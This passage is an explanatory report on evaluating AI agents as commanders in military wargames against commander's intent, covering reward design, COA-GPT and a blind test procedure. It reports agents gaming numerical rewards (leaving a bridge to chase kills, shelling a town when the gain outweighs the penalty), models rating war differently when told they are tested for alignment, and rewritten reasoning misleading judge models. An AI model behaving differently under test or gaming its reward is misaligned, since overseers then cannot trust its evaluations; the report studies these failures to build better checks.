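# Checking AI commanders in military simulation: commander's intent, expert judgement and human oversight

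## AI agents in command roles and what they are checked against

In a wargame, players make the decisions that commanders or political leaders would face in a crisis or war and see the consequences, without any real forces moving. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and consider what a new weapon might change before they buy it. The RAND Strategy Assessment System was already using rule-following expert systems as players in the 1980s, according to Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024).

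Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have widened what AI players can do. Most earlier AI players needed a fixed list of permitted moves, whereas a language model can read a written order and reply with a plan in ordinary prose. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner judges that models can now draft a scenario, play a decent if imperfect enemy and help decide outcomes, and that most of this was limited to demonstrations a year or so earlier.

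An AI commander is an AI agent that makes a commander's decisions in a wargame or simulation. A decision-support tool only proposes or ranks options for a human commander, who decides. There is no general answer to whether either is good enough, because the jobs differ in what the agent controls and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

### Four roles

The most familiar command role for an AI agent is playing one side in a game. US Marine Corps University scheduled an online tournament, Mindgame, for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members, government civilians and contractors face an AI adversary in games involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports the organisers' claim that the agent, from the company Strategy Robot, follows no script and adapts its courses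 of action during the game. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out who does what, where, when and with which forces.

An agent can also adjudicate, or decide the outcome of the players' moves. At the US Army War College, instructors load both student teams' plans for a war over Taiwan into a language model, which identifies where the plans collide and recommends a result. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) reports that the faculty settled large battles themselves, let the model estimate the losses, and had to edit out details it occasionally invented. In the first trial, they gave the model no criteria for judging the plans. It weighed risk against decisiveness and considered how well the plans integrated land, sea, air and other domains and how they handled allies. The instructors learned which criteria the model had used only after it had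 applied them, and found that they roughly matched the curriculum.

An agent used as a staff tool drafts or compares plans before the commander chooses one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of them (often by wargaming) and decision, and matches AI techniques to these steps. Researchers have built prototypes such as COA-GPT, in which a language model writes the candidate plans. The US Air Force tried AI tools alongside its battle managers in the DASH experiments, which *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). The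 digest's material traces to a promotional book from the vendor Scale AI, so it is reasonable evidence that the commands have the tools but poor evidence that they plan better with them.

The last role connects the software to live operational systems, where its output concerns real forces. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. According to Park and colleagues, Claude analysed intelligence and prioritised potential targets. Defense One (2026) reports that Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

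A bad move in the Marine tournament gives the sponsor a dull game. Students learn a false lesson when an adjudicator rules badly, and a bad draft from a staff tool may become the plan. In a live system, a wrong output can affect people very quickly.

### One laboratory, several roles

The roles are distinct in principle, but a single product can fill several of them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works largely for the US government, has built wargaming tools in which a language model can act as a player, a clerk or the referee.

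The US military runs many of its studies on AFSIM, a simulation framework that models weapons, sensors and platforms with detailed physics, and specialists can need a month or more to set up one scenario. This delay prompted work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which first tested whether a language model could do the analyst's job of writing the scheme of operations, feeding it to AFSIM, examining the result and trying again. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a game with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a model, and reports that the team had a new scenario running in under two weeks.

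Two tools followed, GenWar and the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), and Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) explains how they differ. In GenWar, a user describes a move in plain English and the language model only translates it into inputs for AFSIM, which rejects inputs that make no sense and works out what happens. In SAGE, language models take the place of members of a National Security Council, the staff who advise a human player, the enemy's leaders and the neutral arbiter who compares the plans. APL has since set up a GenWar Lab, with one tool for discussion-based exercises and another for games that run on AFSIM. One of the lab's aims is to run perhaps hundreds of games within days and look for patterns in the results (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025).

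The two designs guard against different errors. AFSIM will reject an impossible order, such as landing aircraft on the moon (one APL manager's example), but it will carry out a feasible order that defeats the purpose of the operation. SAGE depends on people to notice nonsense, and James Miller, who directs policy and analysis work at APL, said that with no humans in the game it "loves to go off the rails". Neither design can show a commander whether the agent understood the commander's intent.

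### How an agent arrives at a decision

Most current AI commanders choose their actions in one of two ways, and the method determines where a commander's wishes can enter the decision.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical score. At each turn the agent observes the state of the game, picks an action from those the rules allow, and receives a reward r: points for a destroyed vehicle, say, and a deduction for a lost one. The training procedure looks for the policy, the rule that links situations to actions, with the highest average total

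R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

over a great many simulated games. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ at 0.9, ten points that arrive two turns from now are worth 8.1 today. After each batch of games the procedure makes the actions that led to high totals more likely and the others less so. Hogan and Brennen count reinforcement learning as an effective technique for games with set moves and set consequences. Computational game theory, which Strategy Robot uses for the Marine tournament, also works from numerical payoffs, but it looks for strategies that hold up against an opponent who adapts.

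A language model is trained largely to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trained further to follow instructions. It does not need to have played a particular game before to take a role in it. Snow Globe, the open-source system that Hogan and Brennen built, does this with a simple procedure. At each turn, the program sends the model a record of the game so far, a written persona, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" It then uses the reply as the player's move. In a further call, the model acts as referee and combines the players' plans into a story of the following month. The software randomises the output, so each run, meaning one complete play of a scenario, turns out differently.

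A reinforcement learner receives a commander's wishes only as numbers in its reward, while a language model receives them as sentences. Hogan and Brennen simulated a quarrel between two invented countries over a province. They told each leader to act either as a "dove", avoiding war at all costs, or as a "hawk", putting the national goal first even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. This shows that a paragraph of instructions can change the outcome substantially. The experiment does not show how faithfully a language model follows instructions, because a language model also wrote the outcomes and because a persona that mentions starting a war is much cruder than a real order.

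Fluent prose can also hide poor execution. In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway had language models play a whole wargame alone and then assist human players. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI-only game produced a coherent narrative but had critical procedural failures. The models followed the rules markedly better after staff rewrote those rules in a structured format, though the centre gives no error rates.

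Newer systems combine the methods. The Air Force first used WarMatrix, its new wargaming environment, in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) stresses that human judgement stayed central to adjudication. According to the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing slides, game theory and reinforcement learning generate courses of action, language models help with research and planning, and AFSIM computes the outcome of every engagement. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to identify which component made the decision in question.

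### Commander's intent

Commanders had to guide distant decision-makers long before AI agents existed. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates rely on when the plan no longer fits the situation.

German officers developed *Auftragstaktik*, which English-speaking armies translate as mission command, after Napoleon's way of fighting had defeated armies that relied on rigid lines and blind obedience. The superior set the goal and let the subordinate choose the method. Superiors accepted less control so that subordinates would act without waiting for orders. Mission command was more a way of thinking than a procedure, and it depended on trust. Senior commanders knew their subordinates personally, and subordinates could count on support for whatever they did in good faith.

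The US Army had moved the other way in the 1970s, towards central control, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran was among the events that showed the drawbacks. Commander's intent entered Army doctrine in 1982, in Field Manual 100-5, *Operations*. The 1993 edition defined it as a concise statement of purpose that describes the desired end state. Soldiers two levels down had to understand the statement, which was meant to focus them on success "even when the plan and concept no longer apply". The manual also ruled out using it to summarise the plan. The Army adopted the document, but its definition left out the trust and personal acquaintance behind it, and officers continued to disagree about whether an intent statement should have two parts or five.

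Giving commanders freedom of action can leave their units poorly coordinated. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave commanders an objective, an axis of advance and a deadline, but little else. At one point a brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective, which Dayan later blamed on a lack of strong control.

An AI commander has less to go on than a human one when an order doesn't cover a case. A captain who has served under a colonel for a year can guess what the colonel would say. An agent has only the text or the reward function, and whatever it learned in training.

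### Experts, validation and accreditation

Agents cannot be tested in a war started for that purpose, so much of the evidence about them comes from people. A subject matter expert ("expert" in this report) is a person with military experience of the task who judges the agent's behaviour. Experts provide part of the evidence for validation, the process of establishing that a model or agent represents the real thing well enough for a stated use. Validation based only on experts saying that the behaviour looks right to them is called face validation.

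Accreditation is a decision, not a test, in which the responsible authority reviews the evidence and officially accepts the model for a particular purpose. Both terms depend on that purpose. An AI enemy commander that is good enough for teaching lieutenants to expect a flank attack may be useless for estimating how a real adversary would respond to a blockade, so approval for teaching does not extend to that use.

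### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call an AI commander "good" may mean that it plays well, that it behaves like a human, or that it does what a particular human commander wants. Each claim needs its own evidence. Scores and win rates are evidence of how well it plays. Only a comparison with human decisions can show that it behaves like a human, and judging whether it does what a commander wants requires knowing what that commander was trying to achieve.

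An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that using only language models as players is a category error, because it treats wargaming as a search for the best response, when its real use is to study how people think under strategic conditions. The objection is strong when a sponsor wants to know what a human adversary would do. It is much weaker for the Marine tournament, which needs a hard opponent, and it barely applies to a staff tool, because a commander would welcome a sound plan that no human had thought of.

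Results that seem to concern something else can also raise the third question. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. Each version was run only a few times, so League and Dawson do not claim to know the cause. It is also unclear whether the agent disobeyed anyone. Its objective named a result but set no limit on the means, and a real government with that objective would almost certainly have had limits in mind.

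An invented example shows that the three questions are separate. A battalion holds a town with a bridge, and an enemy company attacks across the river at night. The commander's intent is to keep the bridge usable and under friendly control so that the division can cross at dawn. The simulation awards one point for each enemy vehicle destroyed and deducts one for each vehicle lost. Ten officers play the same position.

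| Option | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Own vehicles lost | Score | Officers who chose it | Usable bridge in friendly hands at dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow up the bridge with half the enemy across | 12 | 2 | +10 | 3 | No |
| Pull back to the high ground behind the town | 4 | 1 | +3 | 6 | No |
| Counterattack and clear the far bank | 8 | 7 | +1 | 1 | Yes |

Only the counterattack serves the commander's intent, but it ranks last both on score and on similarity to what a typical officer would do. An agent that maximises the score blows up the bridge instead, and one that copies the typical officer pulls back. Choosing to counterattack does not by itself show that an agent followed the intent, because it might do so merely to chase enemy vehicles. An intent match therefore requires both the decision and the reason for it to agree with what the commander wanted.

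The designer could try to repair the score by adding a bonus for holding an intact bridge at dawn. Any bonus above nine points would give the counterattack the highest score, and a reinforcement learner retrained on the new score would find it. But if the division then moves its crossing to a ford upstream, the bonus still rewards the agent for losing seven vehicles to hold a bridge that nobody needs.

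## Writing commander's intent so that decisions can be checked against it

A bonus for an intact bridge rewards a condition without giving the reason for it. Written orders, by contrast, tend to give a reason but leave so much open that almost any decision is compatible with them.

In another invented river crossing, a simulated battalion with 40 combat vehicles guards a bridge beside a town. A brigade of 400 vehicles starts to cross at 14:00, at 120 vehicles an hour. The battalion's order reads: "Keep the crossing open until the brigade has passed, by 18:00. Remain able to defend. Fire nothing into the town." The order leaves open whether the battalion may lose half its vehicles to get the last 30 trucks across, and what it should do if enemy mortars in the town start hitting the bridge, though most officers would accept it as clear. An AI commander could follow the order exactly and still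 decide either question in a way that appals its own commander.

### What the statement has to contain

The purpose is the higher-level aim that the task serves. Suppose the brigade has to cross so that it can block a road to the east before enemy reinforcements arrive overnight. Someone who knows this can tell that 50 late tanks are a much more serious problem than 50 late supply trucks. The end state describes the situation that should exist when the operation is over, in terms an observer could confirm. Priorities specify which aim to give up if the battalion cannot achieve them all.

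Acceptable loss is the share of the force that the commander is willing to lose to achieve the result. By 2010, US joint doctrine allowed for this by letting the intent statement include where the commander will accept risk. Limits differ from priorities because they apply no matter how much could be gained by exceeding them.

The statement of intent must also specify when the agent has to stop and ask. US Army doctrine covers this in the commander's critical information requirements, the facts a commander needs in order to decide. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that doctrine lists these separately from the intent. A human subordinate receives both in the same orders, but an agent whose prompt contains only the intent paragraph has no instruction to stop and ask.

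Even a full statement of intent leaves things out. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann separate explicit intent, which the commander has voiced, from implicit intent, the expectations that people in the same force have absorbed over years. A commander who orders a hill taken may expect, without saying so, that the buildings on it will survive. Whoever writes intent for an agent has to state more of these expectations than a human subordinate would need.

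### What commanders write in practice

Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, collected 97 intent statements and found that they often departed from doctrine in content and structure. The shortest had 21 words, the longest had 484, and most had between 76 and 200.

A long intent statement can still be a poor one if it mostly prescribes method. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a brigade commander wrote a statement that began with a purpose, protecting the corps' rear and the build-up of forces behind it, and finished with an end state. In between, he mostly described how to carry out the mission, including which hill the light infantry should go to and how a task force should envelop the enemy's advance guard. A subordinate who failed at one of these tasks would have failed the intent, even if the corps' rear was safe. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander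 asked what his unit was for. The brigade commander replied that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. His reply was a better intent statement because anyone could test a decision against it by asking whether the other task force got through.

Klein also sorted the content of 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises into seven components: the purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the rationale for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals" (outcomes to avoid). Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, reports that only 8 of the 35 gave the higher-level goals, while the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein suspected that the setting partly explained this, since nobody in the exercises played the division or corps. When another researcher asked 76 Australian officers how important each component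 was, they ranked purpose third of eight. The difference may be due to studying another army, or only to a gap between what officers value and what they write.

Anti-goals came last in both studies, but orders for an agent should include them.

Armies also differ over what an intent statement should do. Stewart contrasts orders that set a boundary within which subordinates find their own solution with orders meant to lead them to a particular one. Anyone checking an agent must first choose between these readings. A plan the commander would never have thought of can pass if the intent is a boundary, but if the intent is a particular solution, the plan has to resemble the commander's own. Battalion commanders in a study by Lawrence Shattuck judged their subordinates roughly in this second way. A boundary is usually the better standard for an AI commander, although somebody has to draw it, because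 a check for resemblance would reject a superior plan along with the bad ones.

### Four routes into the agent, and how each goes wrong

Suppose the reward function in the river-crossing simulation gives 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed and deducts 10 for each vehicle lost. If the battalion stays by the bridge, it destroys 6 vehicles and loses 4, for a score of 20. If it chases a retreating enemy company, it destroys 14 and loses 5, for a score of 90. But during the chase, a second enemy group reaches the bridge and blows it up at 16:00, when only 240 of the brigade's 400 vehicles have crossed. The chase scores 70 points higher even though it abandons the commander's purpose.

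A bonus of 100 points for getting the whole brigade across may not be enough to reverse that, because later rewards are discounted. If each turn lasts ten minutes and the fighting happens at 15:00, the bonus arrives 18 turns after the other points. With a discount γ of 0.95, it is then worth 100 × 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 points, compared with them. The agent still leaves the bridge unless the bonus exceeds 70 / 0.95¹⁸, or about 176 points.

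The discount can change how an agent fights, though few commanders will ever see it. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Boron and Darken in which the choice of discount changed which principles of war, such as massing forces, the learned behaviour followed.

Raising the bonus to 200 solves that problem but can lead the agent to break a prohibition. Say the designer has tried to prohibit shelling the town by setting a penalty of 50 points, and shelling enemy observers there would raise the chance of full passage from 60 to 90 per cent. Leaving discounting aside, the shelling gains 0.3 × 200 = 60 points on average and loses 50, so the agent shells the town. An agent trained to maximise reward will break any prohibition written this way when the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

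Published wargame agents have similar rewards. In *Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames by combining intuitionistic fuzzy numbers* (2021), destroying an enemy piece earns 10 points, and so does reaching the control point. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) trains several commanders for the same game on different rewards, including one called "Kamikaze" that pursues the enemy's destruction without regard for its own force. That disregard was deliberate, but scoring also has side effects that designers discover only by watching the agent play. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a 25-point bonus at the end of the game to discourage units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn, presumably because the game would end before the enemy could respond.

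**Written prompts.** The most common fault in a prompt is that it leaves something out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 exchanges between programmers and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later requirements from the project itself, but it could probably have learned the rest only by asking. Programming is very different from war, but there is little reason to expect hurried military orders to be more complete.

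Adding detail does not reliably help. Staff at the US Army's Command and General Staff College used a language model to adjudicate a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that a prompt listing every friendly action produced results that consistently favoured the friendly side, while a shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic results. This was a single wargame, and the staff themselves judged what was realistic. They thought one result, which left friendly combat power at 75 per cent, was too optimistic, then noticed that their judgement rested on an assumption nobody had written down, that air and artillery support would achieve little. When they gave the model that assumption, the figure fell to 55 per cent.

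**Hard constraints.** A hard constraint removes options before the agent chooses among them. In the river-crossing simulation, software could delete every fire order aimed inside the town, so the agent could not choose one however many points it would earn. Limits therefore belong among the hard constraints. But the software can block only the orders it recognises as prohibited. A shell aimed just outside the town may still land inside it, and the software may not treat a request for an allied air strike as a fire order.

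Translating a commander's prose into constraints introduces errors too. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn each player's strategy for the board game Risk into pairs of an intent in words and a condition that a program can test. A search procedure then looked for moves that met the conditions. About 18 per cent of the territories in the extracted constraints were not ones the player had chosen, and the constraints missed about 19 per cent of the territories the player had chosen. One player described the yellow continent as a "get away" from which to reach everywhere else, and spread 14 troops over five territories on four continents, but the system put all 14 on a single yellow territory.

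The commander can also look at a draft plan and object to it. This catches omissions that no one noticed before there was a draft, but a commander can only correct what the display shows, and comments on a plan tend to be about method. In some systems the corrections don't come from the commander. In *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one language model planned for a whole side while others, each playing a single unit, sent back changes with their reasons. Planning stopped when the units had no more suggestions, but their agreement is not evidence that the plan suits the commander.

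### COA-GPT and what its score measured

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model its mission in a prompt, let a human correct the plan, and evaluated the result with a reward function. The system, built at the US Army Research Laboratory, is an early example of using a language model for decision support, and its scores come from the GPT-4 models of late 2023.

The model received the mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from doctrine. One version also received a map image. Within seconds it returned several courses of action, each with a name, a short description of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit. The user picked one, commented in plain language, received a revised plan and approved it. The simulation then played out the approved plan.

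The test scenario, TigerClaw, ran in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and then seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The prompt gave conflicting guidance, because its doctrine excerpts described forms of manoeuvre that orient on the enemy rather than on terrain, while the mission ended with the capture of terrain.

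To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. The first was an instruction to attack the enemy's aviation with both aviation units. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. Both comments prescribe method, like most of the brigade commander's written statement. Goecks and Waytowich interpret the first as a wish to prioritise air superiority, but the comment doesn't include a reason.

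Each version of the system produced five plans, and the simulation ran each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, these 50 runs are closer to five cases than to fifty. Plans scored 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the reinforcement learners. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a skilled human, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the methods it was compared with. Goecks and Waytowich attribute this to COA-GPT giving each unit a single order at the start, while the other methods kept adjusting.

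Seizing the objective earned no points. A force that crossed the river with all 16 units, destroyed all 17 enemy units without a loss and then stopped beside the river would have scored 330 points without completing the mission.

The learned agents in the comparison show how much depends on what the evaluator counts. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, reported average losses in the same scenario:

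| Player | Own units lost | Enemy units destroyed | Points from kills and losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Agent guided by a human demonstration (map images) | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Agent without guidance (map images) | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |

An evaluator who counted only enemy losses would prefer the unguided agent to the guided one, even though the unguided agent lost most of its force. Subtracting friendly losses would put the guided agent ahead, but neither score measures whether an agent achieved the objective.

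Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT produces plans aligned with the commander's intent. They illustrate this with a sequence of three maps on which the plan changes as the two comments required, which is decent evidence that the model could follow explicit instructions. However, they measured only total score, friendly losses and enemy losses, and did not write down an intent and check the plans against it.

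Later work has come closer to checking decisions against intent. Alrashedy and colleagues took their Risk strategies from *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022), in which players placed their troops, described their strategy in words, rated six goals on a 200-point scale and listed up to eight constraints. With 1,053 such examples, they could measure how far an agent's troop placement lay from the player's own. With GPT-4.1, the distance was 0.76 for ordinary search, 0.60 for a direct prompt and 0.51 for search under constraints. However, this measure equates a player's intent with the placement they chose, so an equally good alternative counts as an error.

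They also asked 18 people to play with three versions of the system: one that followed the player's stated strategy, one that only tried to win, and one that was designed to work against the player. Players rated the first as clearly better aligned with their intent, but their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. The sample was small, with an average age under 22, but the result suggests that people may struggle to tell an agent that ignores their intent from one that opposes it.

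There is less evidence about complete military planning systems. Park and colleagues note that public evaluations remain limited, partly because of security restrictions.

### The river crossing as a table of conditions

Making the battalion's order checkable starts with questions for the commander, some of which can be answered by arithmetic. At 120 vehicles an hour, the brigade needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to cross, and it has four hours, so the crossing can close for a total of 40 minutes before anyone is late. Only the commander can answer other questions, such as how many vehicles the battalion may lose.

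| Element | Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The brigade can block the eastern road before enemy reinforcements arrive overnight | **Resists checking.** The simulation stops at 18:00, so this needs judgement |
| End state: passage | All 400 vehicles are across by 18:00 | Count |
| Crossing open | Closures total no more than 40 minutes before the last vehicle crosses | Clock; serves as an early warning |
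| End state: defence | At 18:00 at least 28 of the 40 combat vehicles can move and fire, and they cover both approaches to the bridge | Count the vehicles. **Their positions resist checking** |
| Acceptable loss | No more than 12 combat vehicles | Count |
| Limit | No fire by the battalion, or at its request, is aimed within 300 metres of the town or lands in it | Software blocks the order beforehand; the log shows where rounds fell |
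| Priorities | After the limit, passage comes first and ability to defend second. Enemy losses count for nothing in themselves | Only when a decision forces a choice |
| When to ask | The agent expects to miss a condition. If no answer comes within ten minutes, it follows the priorities and keeps to the limit | The log shows whether it asked. **Whether it should have foreseen the problem resists checking** |

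The Marine Corps Association's *commanders intent defined* tells officers to write intent as a narrative rather than a list of elements. That is sound advice for human readers, so a table like this one should accompany the prose, not replace it. If the two conflict, the prose takes precedence and someone has to correct the table.

The ranking matters when no plan meets every condition. Suppose one plan gets all 400 vehicles across but leaves the battalion with 26 of its own vehicles, and another gets 370 across and leaves it with 34. Each plan breaks a condition, so the agent has to ask. If no one answers, it takes the first plan, because passage ranks above preserving the battalion's vehicles. Without the ranking, an evaluator could fail the agent for either choice.

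"Able to defend" is the hardest phrase to turn into a check. A battalion could finish with 28 working vehicles and still be unable to defend because they are all on the wrong bank of the river. The designer can continue the simulation past 18:00 with an enemy attack on the battalion's positions, or ask experts to judge those positions. A simulated attack tests the positions only against the enemy that the designer thought of, and experts may disagree.

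An intent match also depends on the agent's reason for the decision, which the table doesn't cover. The evaluator has to record that reason when the agent makes the decision.

Before any runs, the evaluator should invent a few outcomes that satisfy every condition in the table and ask the commander whether each would be acceptable. If the commander rejects one, the table is incomplete. For example, most commanders would reject an outcome in which the battalion fires nothing into the town and the brigade crosses on time, but the enemy shells the town to silence guns that the battalion placed among the houses.

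## Testing the agent when the plan fails but the intent still holds

Suppose the river crossing goes exactly to plan. The last of the brigade's 400 vehicles is across by 17:20, and the battalion has no losses. An AI commander that understood why the brigade had to cross would produce this result, but so would one that stayed by the bridge only because the order mentioned it. The run meets every condition that can be timed or counted, but it is no evidence that the agent understood the intent, because obeying the order and serving its purpose required the same decisions.

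To tell whether an agent is following the intent or only the plan, the evaluator has to disrupt the plan. An anomaly is an event that the test designer adds to make the plan unworkable, or to finish it early, while the intent still applies.

### How often officers matched their commander's intent

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, published in the US Army journal Military Review in 2000, reports a test of this kind on human subordinates. Four battalions took part, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs spent a week turning it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back, which gave them far more time to absorb the plan than they would usually have in war.

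An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from carrying out their specific mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the second, the companies had finished their mission fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then responded to the reports, and the battalion commanders judged the responses against what they had expected.

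This produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 per cent, matched their intent, but six of the 17 were doubtful. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the episodes.

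The coincidental matches should not count, because the same misreading could easily lead to a bad decision next time. The three lenient matches may be legitimate if the commander meant the intent as a boundary, but Shattuck does not describe them in enough detail to show whether the commanders were being generous or sensible. Counting them would raise the figure to 14 of 32, or 44 per cent.

Thirty-two episodes are also very few. The 95 per cent interval for 11 of 32 runs from about 20 to 52 per cent (by Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions), and even that is too narrow, because the formula assumes 32 independent episodes. Eight came from each battalion, where four officers worked from the same order, answered the same two reports and faced the same judge. One muddled intent statement could have caused eight mismatches. Statisticians allow for such grouping by dividing the number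 of episodes by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of episodes in each group and ρ is the correlation between episodes in the same group. Shattuck does not report ρ. If it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, the 32 episodes would carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 15 to 61 per cent.

*Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI* (Feldman, Dant and Rosenbluth, 2022) cites research with a similar result, in which subordinates misunderstood their superiors' intent 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

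The officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement. One wanted to reposition a company when there was no time, and the enemy would have struck its flank as it moved. Others ignored information they had about enemy units, refused to act until they knew more, or kept to their assigned mission when a major event next to them had put the larger aim at risk. Some disagreed with their battalion commander about what doctrinal terms meant.

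The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and there was no link in the data between time served and success. With only 16 officers, a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human subordinates have a large advantage over an agent just because they know the person giving the orders.

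Talking through hypothetical cases may do more to bring subordinates' thinking closer to their leader's. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, worked with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team's leader described a scenario, changed it with "what if" questions, and asked subordinates for their answers and reasoning. After 45 to 75 minutes, the subordinates' answers on a rating scale were significantly closer to the leader's. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from answering the same kind of questions twice.

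### The procedure for an AI commander

Shattuck's design transfers to an AI commander with a few changes, mostly at the points where the commanders' own judgements proved unreliable.

1. The evaluator picks a task in the order that is only a means to the purpose, and writes an event that makes the task impossible or completes it. The intent must still favour some decisions over others. If it does not, the test measures guesswork.
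2. Before the agent sees the anomaly, the commander records the decision he or she expects and the reason for it, along with other decisions that would be acceptable and some that would not. The battalion commanders in the study recorded only what they expected, which left them to decide afterwards how much difference to tolerate.
3. The agent receives the anomaly as an ordinary report, in the same format as every other report in the run. Nothing tells it that this is a test.
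4. The software saves the agent's orders, its stated reason, and any working that it wrote before its answer.
5. One person scores the decision against the commander's record without seeing the reason, and another scores the reason. An intent match requires both.
6. The commander then judges the decision too, and someone outside the commander's chain of command compares that verdict with the record. The evaluator reports both match rates. A large gap between them means that the commander is being lenient or that the record was too narrow, and someone has to read the disputed episodes to find out which.

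The third step has a precedent in the original study, whose company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders. Not announcing the test matters at least as much with language models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, while varying the chance of success, domestic support, casualties and cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was added, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. The sentence was unusually blunt, and a model may recognise a test even if nobody announces it, so keeping quiet only reduces the problem.

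Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent may reorder its priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander, and that the two look identical from outside. The scorer therefore needs the agent's reason, but a well-written reason can make a bad decision look better. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models judged the work of other agents. Rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Human scorers may be harder to sway, but it takes little effort to score the decision and the reason separately and hide the reason from whoever scores the decision.

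An agent that asks for guidance about everything will never make a wrong decision, so a request should count as a match only where the commander's instructions called for one. The officers who would not act until they knew more were among the unsuccessful ones.

### Two anomalies at the river

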